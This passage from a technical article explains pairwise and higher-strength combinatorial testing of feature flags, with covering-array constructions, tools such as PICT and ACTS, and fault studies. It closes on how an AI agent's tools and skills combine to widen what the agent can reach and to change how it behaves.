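Every pair of values appears exactly once, so removing any test would leave three pairs uncovered. No test turns on all three flags together. An array of strength 3 would include that case, but for three flags it has to contain all eight configurations.

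The columns can stand for anything a tester controls, such as the idle time in the Claude Code incident. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, five tests for networked printing have columns for the operating system, browser, network type and time of day.

### The construction for on/off flags

A simple recipe gives the smallest possible pairwise array for on/off flags. Suppose a team can afford N tests. In the first test, it turns every flag off. In the other N − 1 tests, it turns each flag on N/2 times, rounded up, and never uses the same set of tests for two flags. With six tests, each flag is on in three of the last five. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so the array has room for ten flags (1 means on):

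| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This works for any two flags. Both are off in the first test. They are on in different sets of tests of the same size, so each flag is on in some test where the other is off. The sizes of the two sets add up to at least N, but both sets are chosen from the same N − 1 tests, so they share a test, in which both flags are on.

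Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The recipe then handles up to

C(N − 1, N/2 rounded up)

flags, and no list of N tests can handle more. When N is even, the reason is fairly short. For each flag, write down the set of tests in which it is on and the set in which it is off, which makes 2k sets for k flags. None of these sets can lie inside another. If every test with A on also had B on, for example, no test would have A on and B off. A result called Sperner's lemma limits such a family to C(N, N/2) sets. For six tests that is 20 sets, and therefore ten flags. The proof for odd N is harder and needs another theorem about overlapping sets.

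*Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) credits the theorem to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer, who published it separately in 1973. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) names several other mathematicians who found it independently at about the same time. The survey's table of known minimum sizes agrees with the formula, with six tests for ten flags and seven for eleven.

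| | Flags | Tests needed | Most flags that number of tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 155 | 11 | 210 |
| GitLab | 403 | 12 | 462 |
| Chromium | 4,824 | 16 | 6,435 |
| Microsoft Office | 12,000 | 18 | 24,310 |

These figures are based on the assumption that every flag is an on/off switch that a tester can set freely. Doubling the number of flags requires only about one more test. For Kubernetes, these 11 tests cover as many pairs as the 156 runs of the one-flag-at-a-time plan.

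Each "test" here is a run of the whole test suite in one configuration, which can require many machines. Chrome's developers lacked the machines for even two configurations, so running 16 would be difficult. A team short of machines could run the 16 configurations once per release instead of after every code change.

The array can include one configuration of the team's choice without adding a test. Swapping "on" and "off" throughout a flag's column keeps every pair covered, because all four combinations of any two flags still appear. The team can therefore make these swaps until the first test matches the configuration it is about to launch, which Hodgson considers the most important one to test. The remaining tests will look less natural. In the Kubernetes array, each flag differs from its launch value in six of the other ten tests, and probably no customer runs configurations like those.

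### Triples and larger groups

For triples there is no such neat formula, but a coin-tossing argument gives a number of tests that is always enough. Suppose a team writes N tests by tossing a coin for every flag in every test. A particular t-way combination, such as A on, B off and C on, appears in any one test with probability 2^-t, which is 1/8 for three flags. The chance that all N tests miss it is (1 − 2^-t)^N. There are C(n, t) × 2^t such combinations for n flags, so the expected number missing from the list is

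C(n, t) × 2^t × (1 − 2^-t)^N.

If this average is below 1, at least one list must cover every combination. If every list missed at least one combination, the average would be at least 1.

A hundred on/off flags have 1,293,600 three-way combinations of settings. If every test sets each flag by a coin toss, 105 tests miss an average of 1.05 combinations and 106 miss an average of 0.92. Because the average for 106 tests is below one, some list of 106 tests must cover every combination. Finding that list may be hard, but a slightly longer one is easy to get. With 140 random tests, the average number missed is below 0.01, so a team has at least a 99% chance of covering every combination.

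The table gives the exact minimum for pairs and the coin-tossing figure for larger groups.

| Flags | Every pair | Every triple | Every group of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 106 | 1,592 |
| 155 | 11 | 116 | 1,762 |
| 403 | 12 | 137 | 2,130 |
| 4,824 | 16 | 193 | 3,078 |
| 12,000 | 18 | 214 | 3,425 |

Going from 100 flags to 12,000 only about doubles the number of tests needed for triples, while going from triples to groups of six multiplies it by about 15. Both follow from the formula. Each random test covers, on average, an eighth of the three-way combinations still missing. Doubling the flags creates about eight times as many combinations, and about 16 more tests offset that increase, so the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of flags. For groups of six, a random test covers only 1/64 of what is missing, so doubling the flags requires about 264 more tests.

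Better designs can reduce these numbers, but the number of tests still grows exponentially with t. Any t flags have 2^t joint settings, and each test covers only one of them, so an array of strength 6 needs at least 64 tests even with only six flags.

For triples, cleverer designs need far fewer tests than coin-tossing, which gives 56 for 12 flags. Lawrence and colleagues report that the minimum is 15. They also describe a construction by Roux that doubles the number of flags with few extra tests. It combines the tests from a pairwise array and a three-way array for the same flags, and gives every flag a twin. Each twin copies its flag in the pairwise tests and takes the opposite value in the three-way tests.

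This covers every triple. If a triple contains a flag, its twin and a third flag, the pairwise tests cover the settings in which the twins agree, and the three-way tests cover those in which they differ. If the three flags come from three different pairs of twins, the three-way tests cover all their settings, because swapping "on" and "off" in a column keeps every combination.

Ten flags need 12 tests to cover every triple and 6 to cover every pair. Adding the two numbers shows that 20 flags need at most 18 tests to cover every triple. Repeating this step gives 26 tests for 40 flags, 35 for 80 and 45 for 160. A team could therefore cover all 4,869,480 three-way combinations of the Kubernetes flags in 45 tests, well under half the 116 from choosing each setting by coin toss.

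Even 45 may not be the minimum. Mathematicians have a general formula for the size of the smallest array only for pairs of on/off settings, plus exact answers in some special cases. For everything else, practitioners relied for years on tables kept by the mathematician Charles Colbourn, which listed the best known sizes for strengths 2 to 6 but did not include the arrays. The tables disappeared in 2025 after Colbourn retired and Arizona State University reorganised its website. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports keeping a copy from late 2024 and has written a package for the statistics language R that builds many of the arrays.

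### Building an array one flag at a time

The recipe for pairs assumes that all flags are on/off and that none of them conflict. Real products seldom meet both conditions, so practical tools usually build arrays with a search procedure. One widely used procedure is IPOG, from Lei and colleagues. It begins with every combination of the first t flags, then adds the remaining flags one at a time. For each new flag, it carries out two steps:

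1. Horizontal growth gives the new flag a value in each existing test, choosing whichever value covers more combinations that are still missing.
2. Vertical growth covers any combinations left over, by filling in blank values in existing tests or by adding new tests.

For pairs, the procedure starts with the four settings of A and B. Adding C by horizontal growth can produce the four tests at the start of this section, leaving no pair uncovered. If the team then adds D, the tests must also cover four pairs of values between D and each of A, B and C, twelve in all.

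| Test | A, B, C | New pairs if D is off | New pairs if D is on | Choice for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off, off, off | 3 | 3 | off (a tie) |
| 2 | off, on, on | 2 | 3 | on |
| 3 | on, off, on | 2 | 2 | on (a tie) |
| 4 | on, on, off | 2 | 1 | off |

These choices cover ten of the twelve pairs. "C off, D on" and "C on, D off" are still missing, and no single test can contain both, so vertical growth adds a test for each. A and B stay blank in both tests because either value will do. If covering a later flag, E, requires particular values of A or B, the procedure can fill in these blanks instead of adding a test.

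The result has six tests, although four flags need only five. The mistake was in test 4, where IPOG turned D off because that covered two new pairs and turning it on would have covered only one. If D had been on in that test, the missing pairs would have been D off with each of A, B and C on, and one extra test would have covered all three. IPOG always chooses the value that covers more new combinations right away, so it can end up with more tests than necessary. In an example from Lei and colleagues with three two-valued settings and one three-valued setting, IPOG produces 14 tests to cover all triples, but 12 are enough.

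An older method, AETG, adds one complete test at a time and tries to make each test cover as many missing combinations as possible. Lawrence and colleagues note that if each test were the best possible, the array would never be larger than the coin-tossing bound. But finding the best test is a very hard problem, so AETG uses a good one instead. Lei and colleagues chose to add one flag at a time because it takes less computation. Other programs start with a finished array and keep changing it to find a smaller one, which often saves tests but takes longer.

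### Rules between flags

If B requires A, then "A off, B on" is impossible, and test 2 of the three-flag array is invalid. Deleting that test would also lose "A off, C on" and "B on, C on", both of which are valid and appear nowhere else. Microsoft's testing tool, PICT, therefore takes such rules into account while it generates the tests. For the dark-mode example, with a third flag for animation, the input could be:

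```
NEW_DESIGN: on, off
DARK_MODE: on, off
ANIMATION: on, off

IF [DARK_MODE] = "on" THEN [NEW_DESIGN] = "on";
```

The rule leaves six valid configurations, and covering every valid pair takes five of them. Two tests must have NEW_DESIGN off, one for each value of ANIMATION, and two must have DARK_MODE on for the same reason. The fifth has NEW_DESIGN on and DARK_MODE off. Forbidding a combination therefore increases the number of tests from four to five.

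A team should write this rule only if the program prevents users from turning on DARK_MODE alone. If it doesn't, the tests will never include the configuration that shows the unexpected white screen.

Rules can also reduce the number of tests, since there are fewer pairs to cover. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five flags, A to E, which need six tests without rules. If D requires E, the minimum is still six. If C also requires E, it falls to five, and if B does too, it goes back up to six. With rules like these, finding the minimum becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case.

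Some values are possible but stop the program from running properly, like the "off" values of Chromium's certificate flags. In the standard array for Kubernetes, each flag is off in 5 of the 11 tests, so one flag that crashed the program when off would ruin all 5. *PICT 3.5*, the manual for Microsoft's PICT tool, explains how to mark such a value as invalid. PICT then puts at most one invalid value in each test, so that one failure cannot mask another. It still covers every pair of valid values in tests without any invalid ones.

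### Flags with many values

Two flags with v and w values have v × w combinations, so a pairwise array needs at least that many tests. The manual's main example is formatting a disk, with six settings that have 7, 7, 2, 3, 8 and 2 values. These give 4,704 configurations before any rules are applied, and covering every pair takes at least 8 × 7 = 56 tests. Lei and colleagues mention a system with 20 settings of ten values each, where as few as 180 tests can cover every pair, compared with 10^20 tests to cover every configuration.

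The number of tests depends much more on how many values each flag can take than on how many flags there are. NIST recommends keeping each setting below about ten values but sees no difficulty with hundreds of settings, and has produced tests for more than 2,000. Chromium's padding flag has around 16,000 possible amounts, so pairing every amount with both values of just one on/off flag would require about 32,000 tests. If a tester picks only a few amounts, the array does not cover pairs that involve the others.

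### Mixed strength

A team may worry about a few flags more than the others, for example those that control payments or private data. It can cover these at a higher strength while covering everything else in pairs. In PICT, this line requests every triple among three named flags:

```
{ PAYMENTS, REFUNDS, GIFT_CARDS } @ 3
```

Suppose ten of the Kubernetes flags are critical. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the smallest array that covers every group of six among ten flags has between 96 and 116 tests. Adding the 11 pairwise tests for the whole product brings the total to at most 127. The coin-tossing figure for covering every group of six among all 155 flags is 1,762. The saving depends on choosing the right ten flags, and Cloudflare's engineers would have had little reason to include a kill switch that they had already used safely several times.

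Grouping settings can also save money when some configurations are expensive to set up. Microsoft's manual suggests putting hardware settings, such as the processor and memory, in their own group. PICT then reuses a few hardware combinations across many software tests, so the team does not need a different machine for each test.

### Adding a flag to an existing array

A team can add a flag without redesigning its existing tests. The standard array with 11 tests has room for 210 flags, so Kubernetes developers could add 55 before they needed a twelfth test. At 13.3 new flags a year, that would take about four years. Each new flag gets a different set of six tests, and the values of the old flags stay the same. GitLab has room for 59 more flags in its 12 tests, also enough for about four years at its recent rate of growth. To remove a flag, the team deletes its column, which leaves all the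 other pairs covered.

IPOG builds an array one flag at a time, so it can extend an existing array to cover a new flag. PICT can take an earlier set of tests as input, called seed rows, and reuse as much of it as possible. It drops columns for flags that no longer exist and skips any old test that breaks a new rule. A team can also use seed rows to require particular configurations, such as one that caused an earlier outage. Keeping the old tests saves the work of rewriting them, but the team still has to run them all again because each one now includes a new flag.

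### Tools and recent algorithms

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance ACTS* offers a free test generator, ACTS, which can handle rules between flags and mixed strengths. By February 2026 it had reached version 3.3, and NIST counted more than 4,500 corporate and university users. NIST also links to CAgen, a fast generator that people can try in a web browser, and distributes a program that measures how many combinations a team's existing tests cover. A team with years of accumulated tests might reasonably start with that program, since the team may need only a few more tests.

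PICT is free too. Microsoft's *Pairwise Independent Combinatorial Testing* describes a companion program that runs PICT from many random starting points and reports the smallest set of tests it finds. This is an easy way to eliminate some of the unnecessary tests that a greedy search produces.

When a test fails, the team still has to find the combination responsible. Suppose that only the first test in the six-test array for ten flags fails, and that a pair of values is the cause. That test has all ten flags off, which gives 45 possible pairs, but 30 of those pairs are also off together in a later test that passed. A few extra runs can distinguish between the remaining 15. NIST has a tool that narrows down the possible causes in this way for larger arrays.

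Recent research has focused on cases the 1973 theorem does not cover. *Existence of 3 anti-cocircular truncated Möbius planes*, a 2025 paper, uses finite geometry to construct arrays of strength 4. For pairwise tests with forbidden combinations, Serra and colleagues developed what they describe as the first integer programming method guaranteed to find the smallest set of tests. Their faster method often finds the smallest set but cannot guarantee it. One or two unnecessary tests matter little to most teams, but the exact method could be worth its computing time when every test is a full run of a browser's test suite.

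## How many faults small combinations reveal

Pairwise testing of the 155 Kubernetes flags takes only 11 runs, but it is certain to reach only the faults that need one or two settings. In most of the collections studied, these make up between 70% and 97% of the known faults. The best evidence comes from the exhaustive test of JHipster, the code generator for web applications, because the researchers knew exactly which of its roughly 26,000 configurations failed. Covering every pair of JHipster's settings took 41 configurations and revealed five of the six faults. Testing 41 random configurations revealed four or five.

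### The interaction rule

The most influential data come from NIST. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each reported failure. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. In code, such a fault might look like this:

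```
if (altitude == 0) {
    if (volume < 2.2) { faultyCode(); }
}
```

This failure needs two conditions, so a pairwise test would reveal it, provided the tester had included a volume below 2.2 among the values.

Kuhn and colleagues read 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

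| Software | Evidence | Share that testing every pair would reveal | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | Bug-tracker reports | More than 70% | 6 |
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | Less than 97% | 6 or fewer |
| Spacecraft planner: correctness and convergence | Known bugs | More than 80% | Not studied |
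| Spacecraft planner: engine and interfaces | Known bugs | About half | Not studied |

The medical figure of 97% is the most impressive, but it covers only a third of the recalls, because the other 233 reports had too little detail to count the conditions. If complicated failures are harder to describe, the figure is too high. The browser and server figures may be too low. When a report left it unclear whether a condition mattered, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) assumed that it did, so some failures listed as needing six conditions may need fewer.

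Kuhn and colleagues found no tendency for finished products to have more complicated failures, although one might expect developers to have already fixed the simple ones. The medical devices had simpler failures than the software still in development. The researchers also mention the USS Yorktown, a warship whose entire network crashed because of a zero in one database field.

In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule: one or two conditions cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. If no fault needs more than t conditions, testing every t-way combination is as good as testing every possible combination. Kuhn and colleagues add that each input must have only a few possible values and that failures must not depend on a complicated order of events. On/off flags easily meet the first requirement. The second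 is harder to meet, as with the Claude Code fault that appeared only on the turns after an idle hour.

Nobody knows t in advance. Kuhn and colleagues suggest finding the largest number of conditions that any past failure in similar software needed, then adding one. If no past failure needed more than four conditions, the team tests every group of five. This gives some margin for error but takes many more runs. For 155 flags, the coin-tossing formula gives about 750 runs for groups of five, compared with 11 for pairs.

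NIST has stated the rule with varying confidence. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the data as "certainly not conclusive" and notes that the faults in one data set were planted deliberately. *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures, in thousands of reports, involve at most six variables. At least one known fault in a C program needs seven options to be off, so six is not a strict limit.

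### Faults in configurable software

NIST's percentages may not apply to flags, which differ from inputs such as a flow rate. Two collections of faults in software with build-time options are a closer match. In *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, Abal, Melo and colleagues (2017) examined 98 bugs from Linux, the Apache web server, the BusyBox collection of Unix tools and the Marlin software for 3D printers. They searched each project's edit history for bug fixes that seemed to involve an option, then worked out by hand which options had to be on or off for each bug to occur. In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) collected 135 faults from 24 projects written in C.

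| Settings needed | 98 bugs (Abal and colleagues) | 135 faults (Medeiros and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 42% | 56% |
| At most two | 85% | 84% |
| At most three | 96% | 93% |
| At most four | 96% | 96% |
| At most five | 100% | 98% |
| At most six | 100% | 99% |
| At most seven | 100% | 100% |

The middle column counts the settings that are enough to trigger each bug. Abal and colleagues also count every option that plays a part, which lowers the figure for two from 85% to 78%. For example, if a bug occurs when C is off and either A or B is on, three options play a part, but a test can trigger it with just A on and C off.

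The two columns agree closely, but they are not independent. Medeiros and colleagues took 30 of their faults from an earlier Linux study, *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, which the 2017 paper extends. Abal and colleagues also warn readers not to draw statistical conclusions from their collection. It favours simple bugs because they included only bugs that someone had found and fixed, gave low priority to very complex fixes, and left out bugs they could not trace.

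The number of settings needed to reveal a fault also depends on what counts as a setting. In Linux, 97% of source files are compiled only if certain options are on. When Medeiros and colleagues included those options for a subset of their faults, the share that needed just one setting fell from 40% to 17%. The same could happen with flags. A fault inside a DARK_MODE check seems to need only that flag, but if users can reach the code only through the new design, it needs the new design's flag too.

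The 98 bugs involved build-time options, and a compiler would have reported 42 of them if the developers had compiled the right configuration. With run-time flags, the compiler checks the code for both values in every build, so it should catch most faults of this kind whatever the settings. The remaining faults may depend on a different number of settings than the 98 bugs as a whole.

Past bugs give a team little help in choosing a few flags to test more thoroughly. Of the 155 options involved in the 98 bugs, 139 appeared in only one bug.

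### Comparing ways to choose configurations

Medeiros and colleagues used their 135 faults to compare ten ways of choosing configurations. For each fault, they checked whether each method chose at least one configuration that contained it. They did this separately for each source file and at first ignored rules between options.

The weakest method, including every optional block of code at least once, reached 90 of the 135 faults. Turning everything on and then everything off reached nearly 80%, as did changing one option at a time. Random configurations reached 124 faults, or 92%. Covering every pair of options reached slightly more, and covering every group of five reached them all. Pairwise testing did better than the 84% in the table because tests that cover every pair also include many larger combinations by chance.

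When Medeiros and colleagues took rules between options into account, using 47 faults from Linux and BusyBox, pairwise testing found 33 faults instead of 39. The program that generated the tests had missed some valid pairs. Pairwise testing also needed 30 configurations per file, while random testing found 39 faults with about four. The researchers could not generate tests of triples for Linux because their program ran out of memory on a machine with 120 GB. A developer of another tool estimated that the job would take months and 1.6 terabytes.

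Linux is an extreme case, with almost 300,000 rule clauses. According to Meinicke and colleagues, feature flags usually have few or no such rules, so pairwise testing of flags should mostly avoid this problem.

### Testing every version of JHipster

All of these collections contain only faults that someone noticed. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues avoided this problem in *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) by testing every configuration of a reduced version of JHipster, a program that generates a web application from the user's choice of database, login method, build tool and other options. They left out a few options, such as Oracle's proprietary database, which reduced the number of valid configurations from 162,508 to 26,256. Two people spent four months building the test system.

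Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. Six faults account for all but 242 of these failures. The researchers blamed those 242 on network errors and their own testing tools.

| Settings that fail together | Failed configurations | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| MariaDB database, Gradle build tool | 3,519 | 13.4% |
| UAA login, Docker | 1,703 | 6.5% |
| UAA login, Ehcache | 1,667 | 6.3% |
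| MariaDB, single application, no search engine, Docker | 1,468 | 5.6% |
| OAuth2 login, SQL database | 649 | 2.5% |
| MongoDB database, social-network login | 128 | 0.5% |

The researchers counted five faults that need two settings, one that needs four, and none that needs only one. Most have mundane causes. The MongoDB fault, for example, came from a missing import statement.

JHipster's developers already tested 12 configurations after every code change, and all 12 worked. They had chosen these partly for popularity, based on anonymous user data. Fewer than 20% of installations used Gradle, which helps explain why they missed the largest fault. It also means that far fewer than 36% of users may have had a failing configuration. The developers defended their choice by arguing that a fault in a popular option, unlike one in a rare option, could force an emergency release.

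Because Halin and colleagues knew which configurations failed, they could measure exactly how many faults each testing plan found. The table gives averages for plans that involve chance. The figures for random samples of 2 and 34 configurations are calculated from the failure counts above.

| Plan | Configurations | Faults found, out of 6 | Faults found by as many random configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
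| Most options on, then most off | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Every setting at least once | 8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| The developers' own choice | 12 | 0 | 2.7 |
| All on except one option at a time | 34 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Every group of four | 374 | 6 | 5.6 |

On JHipster, turning off one option at a time did much worse than random testing. Abal and colleagues had recommended this method because it would have caught 94 of their 98 bugs. It probably suits JHipster badly because many of JHipster's options are alternatives. For example, an application has only one main database, so no configuration can have every option on.

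Pairwise and random testing tend to miss different faults. The pairwise plan presumably missed the fault that needs four settings, since it should expose all the others. That fault affects 5.6% of configurations, so a random sample of 41 has about a 90% chance of exposing it, but only an 18% chance of exposing the MongoDB fault, which pairwise testing is designed to catch. The plan that covered every triple of settings found all six faults, but this was partly luck, because such a plan does not have to include any particular combination of four.

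Even this study could not find every fault. The tests ran only 45% of the lines of Java and 32% of the JavaScript, and the failures in the table are applications that would not compile or build. An application that built but showed customers the wrong data could have passed. Halin and colleagues also tested only one release of one program, JHipster. *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* offers newer data from 2025 on a much larger system, but it covers only a sample of kernels, so the true failure rate remains unknown.

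### Why random tests do nearly as well

The testing experts James Bach and Patrick Schroeder have argued that pairwise testing is oversold. The strong results of random testing give some support to this view, and a short calculation shows why random tests do so well. By the coin-tossing argument, N random tests miss a particular combination of t settings with probability (1 − 2^-t)^N. For 11 tests, the number that pairwise testing of Kubernetes needs, the chances of including it are:

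| Settings needed | Chance that 11 random tests include them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | 8% |

Suppose a program had 135 faults that took the same numbers of settings to trigger as the faults Medeiros and colleagues studied. On average, 11 random tests would reach about 124 of them. A pairwise plan would reach every fault that needs one or two settings. If it did as well as the random tests on the rest, it would reach about 126 in total, so its guarantee would add about two faults.

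Still, when both plans take 11 runs, the covering array's guarantee requires no extra testing. Random tests would leave about 2,000 of the 47,740 pairs of values in Kubernetes untested, and one of these could matter a great deal. Random testing is more attractive when rules between options make a covering array hard to build, as in Linux, or when a team wants to keep adding tests while machines are available.

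A researcher who works on combinatorial testing raised another objection in an interview for Dr. Dobb's *Conversations*, saying that the method makes no sense when only a few inputs interact. That may be true of feature flags, since the code searches and the Office logs linked only 5% to 7% of them to one another. But the searches and logs miss many interactions, and a team rarely has a complete list. Running 11 configurations probably takes less work than finding out which flags the team can safely ignore.

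### Faults that nobody has noticed

The same researcher pointed out that NIST's evidence covers only faults people had already found, and faults that need many settings are harder to find. The JHipster results are somewhat reassuring, because all six faults also appeared in the project's own bug tracker. But the one that needs four settings was the last to be reported and fixed, in late November 2016, more than three months after the release. Anyone who had studied the faults reported by October would have concluded that two settings were always enough.

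Masking can also make small combinations look more reliable than they are. In JHipster, 14 of the 41 pairwise configurations failed. An application that does not build cannot run, so any later faults in those 14 would have stayed hidden. The usual remedy is to fix the known faults and run the same configurations again, which takes time but doesn't require designing new tests.

A more basic problem is that a test can reach a faulty combination without anyone noticing that the result is wrong. The tester needs an oracle, a way of knowing the correct result. In the blogging program, turning on both SMILEY and WEATHER ruins the weather tag but does not crash anything, so a test that checked only whether the page loaded would pass. In *On the Challenges for Creating a Test Suite for Configurable Software Systems*, Ferreira, Diniz and colleagues show a test that would catch the fault by checking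 that the tag becomes "30.0°C".

Few configurable systems have good tests. Ferreira and colleagues found 60 such systems written in Java-based languages, but only 10 had public test suites. They wrote tests for 20 more. To measure the quality of their tests, they made small deliberate errors in the code, called mutants, and counted how many the tests caught, aiming for at least 40%. *Variability Fault Localization* (2021) explains that test quality also affects collections of planted faults, since a system with better tests may contribute more of them.

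NIST replies that combinatorial testing can find many faults without a conventional oracle. Testers can recognize a crash or a failed build without knowing the expected output, and the JHipster failures were all of these kinds. A leaked message or a wrong price is much harder to detect this way because it may look like normal output.

For many teams, better checks would therefore help more than testing larger combinations. Suppose pairwise testing reaches 84% of a program's faults and the team's checks detect 40% of the faults reached, so the team finds about 34% of all faults. If it covered every group of six flags and reached every fault, it would find 40%, but with 155 flags this could take up to 1,762 runs. If it kept the 11 pairwise runs and improved its checks to detect 60% of the faults reached, it would find about 50%.

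## Why an agent's tools combine differently from ordinary flags

Two of an AI agent's tools can interact even if they share no code, because a language model reads the output of one before deciding how to use the other. A programmer looking for interactions between ordinary flags can search for a condition that mentions both, or for a file used by the code behind each flag. When the flags turn on tools, the only connection may be a few lines of text that appear in the model's input for a single request.

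### How an agent uses its tools

An agent's program calls the language model in a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
context = systemPrompt + describe(enabledTools) + userRequest
while true:
    reply = model(context)
    if not isToolCall(reply):
        return reply
    context = context + reply + run(reply)
```

The context is everything the model reads before it replies. It starts with the system prompt, a description of each enabled tool, and the user's request. The model then writes either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its inputs. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again.

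Tool flags affect only `enabledTools`, in the top line. No line contains two flags, so the code searches that linked 7% of ordinary flags to one another would find nothing here. Variational execution, which shares work between configurations, would not help much either, because each capability set changes the model's input from the start. In practice, a team has to run the agent to see how it combines its tools.

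Tools can also interfere with each other by filling up the agent's context, much as two flags can by using up the same memory. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a 2025 survey of 1,470 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Among the tools that the researchers could call, the median output was 98 tokens, but one tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could read at once. An agent that calls this tool may be unable to finish its task, even if all its other tools work.

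### What a set of tools makes possible

Suppose an agent has three tools. One reads files, one looks up addresses in a contact list, and one sends messages.

| Tools on | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| None | Answer from what the model already knows |
| Files | Show the user what a file contains |
| Contacts | Show the user somebody's address |
| Messages | Send the user's text to an address the user supplies |
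| Files, contacts | Show the user a file and an address |
| Files, messages | Send a file's contents to an address the user supplies |
| Contacts, messages | Send the user's text to anyone in the contact list |
| All three | Send a file's contents to anyone in the contact list |

If a user asks an agent with all three tools to send Maria the budget, it can open the file, find her address and send her the figures. The model copies the figures from one result and the address from another into the message. This is convenient if Maria is supposed to see the budget, but otherwise it is a leak, even though every tool works as its developers intended.

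The reach of a capability set is everything that some sequence of calls to its tools could bring about. In the example, the agent needs all three tools to send a file to someone whose address the user has not given. A team could not discover this by testing the tools one at a time or in pairs, and the four-run array for three flags would miss it because no run has all three on. Real tools overlap more than these do. For instance, if the budget file contains Maria's address, two tools are enough.

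The same problem arises with skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that add an ability to an agent. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) notes that all of a user's installed skills work in one session, so the agent has all of their capabilities. The paper lists ten forbidden patterns of capabilities and classes a skill as individually unsafe if it matches one by itself. A reviewer who checks skills one at a time will miss any pattern that is split between two of them. The paper also acknowledges that a skill that passes the check may still be harmful, because the ten patterns may not cover everything.

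### What the agent does with its tools

An agent's reach is what it could do, while its behaviour is what it actually does, how often and how well. Adding a tool can change the agent's behaviour even if the model never calls it, because the tool's description is in the context and gives the model one more option to consider at every step.

In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne use the title term for cases where adding an otherwise reasonable tool makes an agent, or a team of agents, worse at its task. Microsoft gives the example of Magentic-One, a team of agents that can browse the web and type commands. If its developers also connect it to the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the agents can do the same job through the browser, the command line or the server. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser does not switch it on the command line,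 so the agents may lose track of which branch they are working on. This example is a prediction, without measurements.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews several studies of how longer tool lists affect models, including one that went from 1 tool to 11,100 and found a clear decline in performance. Models also made more mistakes when the list contained similar tools. *JTPRO* (2026) compared lists of 500 and 1,000 tools and found that the longer list mainly made models worse at choosing a tool. Once they had the right one, they still filled in its inputs fairly well.

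*Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that on a science benchmark, going from 100 tools to 500 did not consistently help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a larger library is more likely to contain near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. A search program may then fetch the wrong one, and even if it fetches both, the model has to tell them apart.

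Long tool lists also cost money. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that tool descriptions can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the model reads the user's request. It also found that models were 10 to 16 percentage points less accurate with 100 search results than with 10, although the longer list almost always contained what they needed. The paper argues that long tool lists cause the same problem.

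A common remedy is to show the model only the tools that seem relevant. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 121 tools and reports that shorter lists made tool calls more accurate. When the search program selected a single tool, it chose the right one 92.1% of the time. In the other 7.9% of cases, the model never saw the right tool, so this method can cause new failures.

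Adding tools does not always make an agent worse. *TimeART* (2026) tested two models on questions about data that change over time, increasing the number of tools from 5 to 21. One was Qwen3 8B, a small general-purpose model, and the other had been trained with these tools.

| | 5 tools | 21 tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.48% | 40.31% | −3.17 |
| Trained model | 48.50% | 57.05% | +8.55 |

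The formula for I gives an interaction between training and the longer list of 57.05 − 48.50 − 40.31 + 43.48 = 11.72 percentage points. A team that measured the effect of 16 extra tools on one of these models and assumed it was the same for the other would get the direction wrong.

Results vary among stronger models too. *TRACER* (2026) tests a program that picks a few tools at each step, based on what the agent has done so far. On the main benchmark, three of four models chose the right tool more often from 5 tools than from all 128, including GPT-5.4, which improved by 4.7 points. The fourth, Grok-4, did 0.3 points worse, which is well within the noise. On a banking benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 both did better with the full list, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively. Shorter lists usually help, but a team can't assume they will with its own model and tasks.

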